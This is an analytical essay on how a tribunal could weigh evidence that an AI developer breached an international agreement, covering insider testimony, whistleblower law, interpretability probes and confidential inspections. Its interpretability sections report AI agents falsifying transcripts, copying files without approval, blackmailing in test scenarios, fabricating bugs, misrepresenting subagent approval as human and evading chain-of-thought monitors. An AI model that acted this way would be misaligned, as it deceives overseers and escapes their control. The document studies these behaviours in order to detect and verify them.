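Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He smuggled in a camera, took about 60 photographs and gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London. The forged Hitler diaries had embarrassed the newspaper in 1983, so it consulted experts, including Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American nuclear weapons, and the British physicist Frank Barnaby, who questioned Vanunu at length. They found his account credible, and the newspaper published it in October 1986.

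The photographs supported some of Vanunu's claims better than others. They showed equipment and models of bomb parts, but not how many bombs Israel had. The newspaper's estimate of 100 to 200 relied on Vanunu's figures for plutonium production, and some specialists thought it too high.

Israeli agents abducted Vanunu before the story appeared, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. Israel would hardly have punished him so severely for revealing secrets if he had made them up. Similarly, a developer that sues an engineer for leaking its files will find it hard to argue that the files are forgeries.

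The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Iran's government, was a much weaker source. In August 2002 it announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. It did not explain convincingly how it knew, and it wrongly described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel. Some later reports suggested that an intelligence service had supplied the information. But the group had given a location, which anyone with satellite images could check. Independent analysts identified a probable uranium enrichment plant there that December, and IAEA officials saw centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in February 2003.

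The inspectors did not have to trust the group, and its success at Natanz was not a good reason to trust it later. In 2015 it announced another secret site, in Tehran, and published a photograph that it said showed a heavy door there. The same picture turned out to be on an Iranian company's website.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. After he left, Iraq admitted much more about its biological weapons and gave inspectors a large collection of documents from his farm. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection as evidence of Iraqi deception but left out his claim that the weapons had been destroyed. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical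 weapons in 1991.

There was reason to doubt Kamel, because he had helped deceive inspectors for years and Iraq had few records of the weapons' destruction. But he wanted Western help to replace Saddam, and would probably have got more of it by saying that the weapons still existed. His claim that they no longer existed went against his interests, which should have given it more weight. A tribunal should assess each of an insider's statements separately. If it relies on one and rejects another, it should publish both and explain why.

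### Why testimony needs corroboration

A sensible rule would allow an investigation to open on an insider's testimony alone but require independent corroboration for a finding of breach. Scottish criminal law similarly requires evidence from at least two sources for the essential facts, and the US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction.

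The probabilities also tend to support the rule. Assume that an insider comes forward in 30% of real breaches, and that someone makes a false accusation in 1% of cases with no breach. The likelihood ratio is 30. With a prior of 2%, one accusation raises the probability of a breach to

(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 38%

Under the illustrative thresholds used earlier, a probability of about 38% would justify an inspection (10%) but not sanctions (50%). A second accusation of the same strength would raise the probability to about 95% if it were fully independent, but the probability would stay near 38% if the second engineer was repeating what the first had told him.

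The main objection to requiring corroboration is that it protects the most secretive offenders. If a manager gives an order aloud to one engineer, nothing may corroborate the engineer's account, and a developer that knows the rule will avoid writing things down. The International Criminal Court's rules forbid its judges to require corroboration as a matter of law, particularly for sexual violence, which often has no other witnesses.

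This objection is a good reason to define corroboration broadly, so that it includes records as well as testimony from a second person who heard the order. Records might show that the manager called the engineer minutes after the alert, and that the engineer then switched off the monitoring system. That would support her account, though it would not prove what the manager said. A tribunal could also let convincing but uncorroborated testimony support a finding of reasonable grounds, while requiring corroboration for fully conclusive evidence. Some guilty managers would escape the stronger finding, but without this requirement one person's lie could ruin a company.

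### What AI insiders have disclosed

Most of the recent public departures from AI companies have come with warnings rather than testimony about a specific event. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" when he resigned in February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Another Anthropic researcher resigned in September and said that AI could kill everyone within a decade, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Researchers may be well placed to judge such dangers, but these statements include no date, server or document that an inspector could check.

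David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned with a general complaint. He wrote in an essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". A tribunal could ask him narrower questions, such as whether anyone had removed an unfavourable test result from a report. He would know this first-hand, and the tribunal could check his answer against earlier drafts.

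Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the company accused them of giving the information to an outside safety organisation. Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property and says the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext.

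The dismissals do not show whether OpenAI crossed any line in July. But the two researchers who worked on the investigation may know things that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine, such as how staff handled the June alert. Each side now has a reason to make the other look bad, so a tribunal should compare their accounts with the original tickets. The three who were dismissed also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

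### Which disclosures the law protects

Better protection for whistleblowers would make their silence stronger evidence that no breach occurred. If insiders come forward in 30% of real breaches and make false accusations in 1% of cases without one, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, and lowers a 20% prior probability of a breach only to 15%. If protection raised the 30% figure to 80% without producing more false accusations, silence would lower the same prior to about 5%, so developers that obey the rules would benefit too.

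The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees for reporting dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported a harmless case of self-copying might therefore have to show why she feared harm on that scale.

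If she sued over her dismissal, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to it. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This division of the burden is sensible because the company controls most of the evidence about its reasons.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" without requiring that the danger be potentially catastrophic. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch consider this standard better suited to AI because many of the risks are uncertain and not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed up the bill's passage by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending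 on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A separate federal package could displace part of the existing protection. According to the office of one of its authors, the package would replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

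The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, if EU law governs their working relationship. To be protected, they need only reasonable cause to believe the information is true. Koivula and Koch warn in their guide to these rules that it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The example case began with an internal test, so a European engineer in the same position could not be sure of protection.

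| Law | Who has protection | Who may receive the report | Foreign or international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people inside the company | None named |
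| EU Whistleblowing Directive | People whose working relationship EU law governs | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies and, in limited cases, the public | EU bodies only |

None of these laws expressly protects a report to a foreign government or to an inspectorate outside the EU. The US bill mentions "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without defining the term, so a lawyer could argue that a foreign agency qualifies. An insider who relied on that argument would be risking their career, because every recipient the bill specifically identifies is American or inside the company.

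A Californian can use the EU's channel but gets no EU protection from retaliation, as AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains. AIWI, a support group for AI insiders that gave limited advice on the channel, says Americans may sometimes qualify for protection under US securities law instead, but only if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders.

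The engineer in the example case would therefore take a serious risk by contacting State A, and State B might treat her as a spy. Few governments would agree to protect employees who report to a rival state. Governments might agree to protect employees who report to a joint inspectorate, and an AI agreement should require this protection.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Contracts can silence people whom the law would otherwise protect. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Insiders also complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require them to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, according to Transformer's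 *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI later published a whistleblowing policy, but it sends reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

SB 53 bans contracts that prevent the disclosures it covers, and under the US bill employees could not sign away their rights. Neither text lists outside safety organisations among the protected recipients. A researcher who took concerns to METR, for example, could not rely on these provisions, even if METR was better able than a regulator to understand the concerns. An AI agreement could let the inspectorate designate expert groups to receive reports on its behalf.

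### Anonymity and the right to answer

An anonymous tip can be enough to start an investigation. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can submit documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. But if a tribunal does not know who a source is, it cannot check whether the source was at work when the reported events happened, or whether two anonymous tips came from the same person.

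The accused developer also has a right to answer. If it doesn't know who the engineer is, it can't show that she was on holiday during the test or had threatened to ruin her manager. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Doorson v. the Netherlands* (1996) that a criminal conviction should not rest solely or to a decisive extent on anonymous statements, and that is a good rule for an AI tribunal too.

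A workable compromise is for the tribunal to learn the engineer's name and question her in private. The developer would receive the substance of her account and could submit written questions. In a small team, the substance may be enough to identify her, so the tribunal should warn her before it shares anything. If she withdraws, the tribunal can still use her account to decide which records to request.

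### Stolen documents and planted sources

An insider who takes documents chooses which ones to take, and may leave out context. For example, an email in which a manager writes "let it run" could look damaging to a tribunal that hasn't seen the next email, which makes clear that he meant a different test. The tribunal should therefore order the developer to produce the whole exchange.

Original files also help to establish authenticity. Koivula and Koch advise insiders to photograph a work screen with a personal device, because an employer might detect a screenshot. This is safer for the insider, but a photograph does not preserve the file's history and is easier to fake. Insiders might do better to copy very little and tell inspectors the names and locations of the files. In the EU, this would also reduce their legal risk, because the law allows them to disclose trade secrets only when necessary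 to expose a breach.

State A could pay an employee to lie, or place its own agent in the company. The developer could give a suspected leaker a forged document, wait for her to publish it, and expose the forgery to discredit everything else she had said. The tribunal could check for a planted source by asking about unpublished details of the test, and about an alert that never happened, which someone coached by State A might claim to remember. State A should also have to disclose any money or asylum it had offered the witness.

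These checks would not expose a planted source who really worked on the test, which is another reason to require corroboration. They also require the tribunal to question the source. In 2003 the United States presented to the UN false claims about mobile weapons laboratories from Curveball, an Iraqi defector whom the CIA had not been able to interview. If State A will not let the tribunal question its engineer, the tribunal should treat her account as a lead and give it no weight in the finding.

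## Interpretability and reasoning-trace evidence

Even if the log in the example case proves that the agent sent the files, the developer might argue that the agent misunderstood an engineer's request for a backup. The copying would still breach the rule if nobody had approved it, but a misunderstanding might justify a milder response. Under a red line against deceiving human overseers, whether there was a breach could depend on what the agent understood.

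Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, and a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Neither kind of evidence shows what the developer knew, so proving that depends on the company's own records.

### What investigators can read

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Investigators can analyse or alter these activations, or they can read the model's reasoning trace.

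| Method | How it works | What it could show in a breach case |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple classifier learns to tell two kinds of activations apart, such as honest and deceptive | Whether the agent's activations resemble those of known deception |
| Features | A second program breaks activations into recurring patterns (a "dictionary"), which researchers then label | Whether a pattern linked to tests or missing permission was active when the agent acted |
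| Intervention | Researchers remove or add a pattern and run the model again | Whether the pattern affected the agent's behaviour |
| Reasoning trace | Investigators read what the model wrote before it acted | Whether the agent wrote that it was in a test, hiding something or exceeding its authority |

Developers are unlikely to store every activation, but inspectors can usually recompute them by feeding the saved transcript through the same version of the model. The transcript must be complete and genuine. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts, and replaying a falsified transcript would produce activations from a run that never happened.

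### Deception probes and their false alarms

Researchers train a probe on examples with known answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used pairs of truthful and deceptive examples to find a direction in the activations that separates the two. The probe then scored each token of a new response, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in 2025.

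A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested AI agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. With the probe set to flag 2% of neutral turns (single steps in a transcript), it caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification. With a limit of 1%, it caught 18.9%.

It is tempting to divide 56.8% by 2% and report a likelihood ratio of about 28. But the 2% is a rate per turn, while the 56.8% is a rate per transcript. Suppose an inspector flags a transcript whenever any turn crosses the threshold, and an honest transcript has 20 turns with independent errors. The chance of a false alarm is then

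1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, which would raise a prior of 20% to only 30%.

The probe in that test read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts produced earlier by another company's model, Google's Gemini. Such a probe could help inspectors find suspicious transcripts, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it acted.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* also found that a probe's failure can wrongly suggest that a model has learned to hide what it knows. Probes that had learned to read the true answer from honest runs scored near zero on deceptive ones, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Because the true answer and the model's answer are the same in an honest run, these probes may have learned to predict the model's answer. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive runs scored 1.000, so the information was still present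 in the deceptive runs.

Choosing a probe after seeing the results can also make the method look better than it is. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe beat the baseline by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results beat it by 0.108. On synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception also often beat the baseline, so an expert witness can choose a probe before seeing the results.

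### Reading unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is using but has not written down. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much the current activations incline the model to produce that token, now or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand varied texts so that it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one context. The lens outputs a ranked list of words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory in which only a small part of the brain's activity is available for deliberate reasoning and report.

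In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read fictional company emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the activity linked to "fake", "simulation" and similar words. They ran six prompts 30 times each, with and without the change.

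| | Unaltered model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Altering the activations changed the behaviour, which makes this much better evidence than a list of suspicious words. It supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the test. An inspector could use a similar experiment to check whether an agent's clean test results depend on recognising tests. But the altered model is not the one people use, and in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone.

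Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug and made one up. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course, and then "fake". In another, the model had a subagent (a second AI agent working under it) approve its action, then presented the approval as coming from a person. The lens listed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote that message.

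The second transcript resembles the example case, where the dispute is about human approval, but the transcript alone shows that no human gave approval. The lens could add only that the model had not honestly confused the subagent with a person, and even that depends on how one reads the words. The researchers took "fake" to mean that the model had recognised an artificial situation in the blackmail experiment, but that it was faking something in the audit. Each reading is reasonable in its context, but in a breach case the first would suggest that the agent thought nothing was at stake, and the second that it was deceiving someone.

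### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test these methods on models in which they have deliberately planted faults. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. In a blind exercise in 2025, four teams tried to discover this objective. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

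The successful teams could examine the model's activations, but they also had its training data, so their success doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough. Because all four teams examined a model with a planted objective, the exercise could not measure how often a team would report such an objective in a model that had none.

When Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on the same objective, they did include a control model without it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on the lens's lists for the model with the planted objective across three kinds of prompt, including unrelated ones such as a multiplication problem. Neither word ever appeared for the control model. But the researchers knew which words to count because they already knew the objective, and an inspector looking for an unknown fault would not have that information.

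Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The lens produced words such as "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary coding requests, but these words were already common in an earlier version of the model that had been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet learned to cheat. The lens may therefore detect deception as a topic as well as an inclination to deceive.

### Reasoning traces

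A tribunal can read a reasoning trace without special tools, but the trace is useful only if the model writes down what affects its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

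OpenAI points out that these results come largely from such adversarial tests. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its evaluations suggest that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take Astra's design further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

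The decline affects incriminating and clean traces differently. Suppose 60% of agents that deliberately exceed their authority write that they are doing so, and 1% of other agents write something similar. An incriminating trace then has a likelihood ratio of 60, and a clean trace has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.40. If the 60% falls to 20%, an incriminating trace still has a ratio of 20, but a clean trace's ratio rises to 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81. State A would find fewer incriminating traces, though each would still be strong evidence. The developer could no longer rely much on a clean trace.

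### The Daubert questions

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges five questions to consider about scientific evidence: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The *Frye* test, from 1923, relied on general acceptance. A Florida court considered that test in 1988 before the first use of DNA evidence in a US criminal trial, according to National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient*.

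An AI tribunal would not be bound by *Daubert* and would probably admit most interpretability evidence, but the *Daubert* questions would still help it decide how much weight to give that evidence. The methods do best on testability, because researchers can try them on planted faults and alter activations to see what changes. Error rates are their greatest weakness, because the published figures come from particular test sets and nobody knows how often a probe or lens would wrongly implicate an agent in a real dispute.

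In an unusual form of peer review, Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the lens, as it explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper changed partly in response to their queries. This was real scrutiny, but Anthropic chose the reviewers, and these two had helped develop the theory that inspired the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which is useful but much less demanding than repeating the blackmail experiment.

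No agreed standard specifies which words, layers or thresholds an examiner should use. Researchers accept probes and lenses as research tools, which is a much weaker endorsement than accepting them as proof that a particular agent deceived someone.

### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts have considered a rule for AI output, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The rule would require a party offering such output without an expert witness to show that the output meets the reliability requirements for expert testimony. If State A's expert presented a probe result in a US court, the existing Rule 702 would apply instead.

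The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May but chose not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June the committee's parent committee sent the rule back for more study, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes a meeting in Boston on 15 October where panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

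The committee's draft note is still a good guide for an AI tribunal. It tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the method in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that result unreliable. But a party may overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by producing studies that show a low error rate. State A could therefore rely on a probe that nobody fully understands, as long as it could prove how often the probe is wrong.

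### Is it a direct window?

Supporters of interpretability argue that it offers the only direct view of a model's internal state. A model can behave the same way whether it is honest or has recognised that it is being tested, and it may leave its reasons out of its written reasoning. The blackmail experiment is their best example, since the unaltered model's behaviour gave no sign that it would ever attempt blackmail.

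Critics answer that even if the measurement is direct, its meaning has to be interpreted, and several interpretations may fit. The Jacobian lens has more word directions than the activations have dimensions, so different combinations of words can add up to the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer combinations of only a few words, but the number they allow is somewhat arbitrary. They also accept that the lens misses many multi-token concepts and might not reveal a well-practised misbehaviour. Finding no sign of misbehaviour with the lens is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

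An examiner can also choose the explanation after seeing the results. Listing the top 20 words at 40 layers for each of 5,000 tokens produces 4 million entries. If "secret" filled one entry in 100,000 by chance, it would still appear 40 times, and the examiner could show the most incriminating one.

The critics are right to object to relying on striking words picked from a single transcript, but their objections are much weaker when the examiner chose the words, moments and threshold in advance and then showed that the method works on cases with known answers.

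For the example case, an independent laboratory could prepare 200 transcripts from the same agent, 100 with unauthorised copying and 100 with approved backups. Two teams would analyse them separately without knowing which were which. Suppose both teams flagged 80 of the transcripts with unauthorised copying and none of those with approved backups. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be about 27, which would raise a prior of 20% to about 87%. That would meet the earlier illustrative threshold for sanctions but not the one for deleting the model.

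The transcripts should also vary in ways unrelated to guilt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable design, testing probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk and formal academic prose. A probe that reacted to an engineer's slang would be useless as evidence, even if it had scored well in the laboratory.

A causal test also needs a control. If removing the activity linked to "unauthorised" changes what the agent does, the examiners should remove an equal amount of unrelated activity and check that the agent's behaviour stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues used such a control in another experiment, where they planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model to report it. Disabling the components that spread such concepts through the model cut the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random components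 did not reduce it.

Both sides' experts should be able to run these tests on the same sealed copy of the model. A developer with sole access could try dozens of probes and publish only the one that cleared its agent.

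## Evidence that is hazardous, secret or proprietary

Experts from both sides could test a sealed copy of the agent, but anyone who broke the seal would have the model. If the developer also works for State B's armed forces, its logs could reveal military secrets.

Some evidence is dangerous in itself. If a red line forbids models that give usable help with making a biological weapon, the best proof of a breach would be a transcript of a model giving that help, and everyone who read it would get the help too.

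### The trade-off between assurance and exposure

States seldom agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is mainly because the access that proves compliance also reveals information an enemy could use. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

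Their model makes the first requirement precise. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to cheat produces the forbidden weapon within a given period, and τ the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheater loses if the agreement collapses, G is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat if

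[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − *k*

Suppose, using invented values, that S is 10, G is 50 and *k* is 1. Inspectors then need to detect at least 33% of attempts if λ is 10%, and about 88% if λ is 20%. If any inspection able to detect more than 60% would expose enough to make an attack tempting, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. The faster a violation pays off, the more intrusive inspections have to be, which is a problem for AI agreements.

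Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections could not convince the outside world that the programmes had ended.

The trade-off is worse when other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the agreement limits. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning it into weapons could require visits to many military bases. An AI data centre is more like a military base, since the same machines may hold the weights, the training code and customers' data. Inspecting it also carries a risk that looking at a missile does not, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself.

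In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Real inspectors do make false accusations. This gives an innocent developer a reason to want more openness, because giving inspectors access may be its only way to clear itself.

### Managed access

A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. Under the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, or let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random to inspect. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected breach. Inspectors begin with the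 least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material.

These rules would need changes for AI, because the inspected state could hide most of the evidence by logging off its computers. It also has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving during that time, but they may not search people, so an employee could walk out with the logs on a drive. An AI inspectorate should therefore seal the records first and negotiate access afterwards. Random selection is also a poor way to find traces of a single event. If the agent's transfer left traces on only one of 50 servers, inspectors who chose ten at random would have a 20% chance of including it.

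No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so exercises are the best evidence of how managed access works. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site under an imaginary disarmament treaty. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and the design of the warhead containers. The inspectors could not identify routes for diverting material or judge whether their seals would work.

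The hosts' instructions to put security first and only react to requests partly determined the result. Still, the two governments sensibly concluded that visits arranged on the spot are unlikely to be very useful. An AI agreement should specify in advance which records inspectors may read, and define terms such as "test run" and "outside server".

### Answers limited to yes or no

An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. Norway and the United Kingdom built one that measures radiation from plutonium and reports whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. They tested it on real plutonium but still call it a research tool. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that fear of leaks had prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty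 years.

The host has to be sure that an information barrier leaks no secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that neither side can fully check a modern chip, because its millions of components are too small for X-ray imaging. They built a barrier from about 500 large analogue parts, only 15 of which handle the raw signal. It counts the neutrons that pass through an object in two agreed time windows, and a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness disguises the counts.

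The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and they have not worked out how to certify the detector and cables. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes another approach, which compares two objects without electronics and never records data about either.

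Nobody can run a large AI model on 500 analogue parts, so a similar box for AI would need a chip that neither side can check. A panel of people could do the same job. In the biological weapons case, two cleared biologists could question the model in a secure facility and report only whether its answers met a criterion fixed beforehand. The tribunal could include, under code names, a model known to give such help and one known not to, and publish whether the biologists told them apart. Outsiders would still have to trust that the criterion was sensible and that the biologists had not counted textbook information as meeting it.

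Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a secret when combined. Twenty of them can identify one possibility among more than a million, so State A could discover the exact size of a training run by asking whether it exceeded one figure after another. The parties should therefore agree on the questions before the inspection begins.

### Closed evidence and sealed annexes

A tribunal can also restrict who sees the evidence. If the judges in *Corfu Channel* had read Britain's naval orders in private, for example, they would not have had to guess what was in them.

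The World Trade Organization has detailed rules for handling confidential evidence because its disputes often depend on companies' prices and contracts. The procedures in the WTO's *United States – Conditional Tax Incentives for Large Civil Aircraft* distinguish business confidential information, whose disclosure could cause harm, from highly sensitive information, whose disclosure could cause "exceptional harm". Governments designate representatives and outside advisers as "approved persons" to handle such material. If the panel rejects a confidentiality label, the government that submitted the information can remove the label or withdraw the information.

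That right of withdrawal suits a government that offers its own evidence, but it would be dangerous if it covered logs that a tribunal had ordered a developer to produce. The developer could label a damaging log as highly sensitive, lose the dispute over the label, and then withdraw the log.

In the example case, the developer's lawyers could read its logs, but State A's evidence might include secrets it refused to show them. In immigration and terrorism cases that involve secret evidence, Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates. A special advocate reads the evidence and challenges it on the accused's behalf, but afterwards generally can't discuss the case with the accused without permission. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must receive enough information to give their advocates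 effective instructions. An AI tribunal should give an accused developer at least that much information.

The tribunal could then publish its finding and put the sensitive evidence in a sealed annex. The WTO's *United States – Large Civil Aircraft (2nd Complaint)* (2019) marks each place where the panel removed confidential text, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. The WTO's appeal report in that dispute lists a separate appendix for highly sensitive information. An AI tribunal should also publish its reasoning, any dissents and the kind of evidence behind each conclusion. For example, it could safely reveal that a log tied the transfer to the agent but withhold the log itself.

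### Hashes, partial re-runs and attestation

Cryptography can reduce how much the parties have to take on trust, and the simplest method already works. A developer can commit to a file by giving its hash to the inspectorate on the day of a test. If a dispute arises, the developer produces the file, and anyone with access to it can recompute the hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since that day.

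The developer can also commit to a whole log and later reveal only part of it. It adds a random number to each entry, so that outsiders can't guess the contents from the hash, and hashes the result. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeats this until one is left, and gives that one to the inspectorate. To reveal one entry out of a million, it supplies that entry, its random number and about 20 other hashes. The inspectorate can then recompute the final hash without seeing any other entry. The inspectorate should choose which entries to open, because the developer would choose the harmless ones.

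Like a hash chain, this method can't catch entries that were false from the start. Warhead inspectors face an equivalent difficulty, which participants at a 2011 workshop held by Norway and the United Kingdom called the "initialization problem." Inspectors can track an object perfectly and still not know whether it was genuine when they first sealed it.

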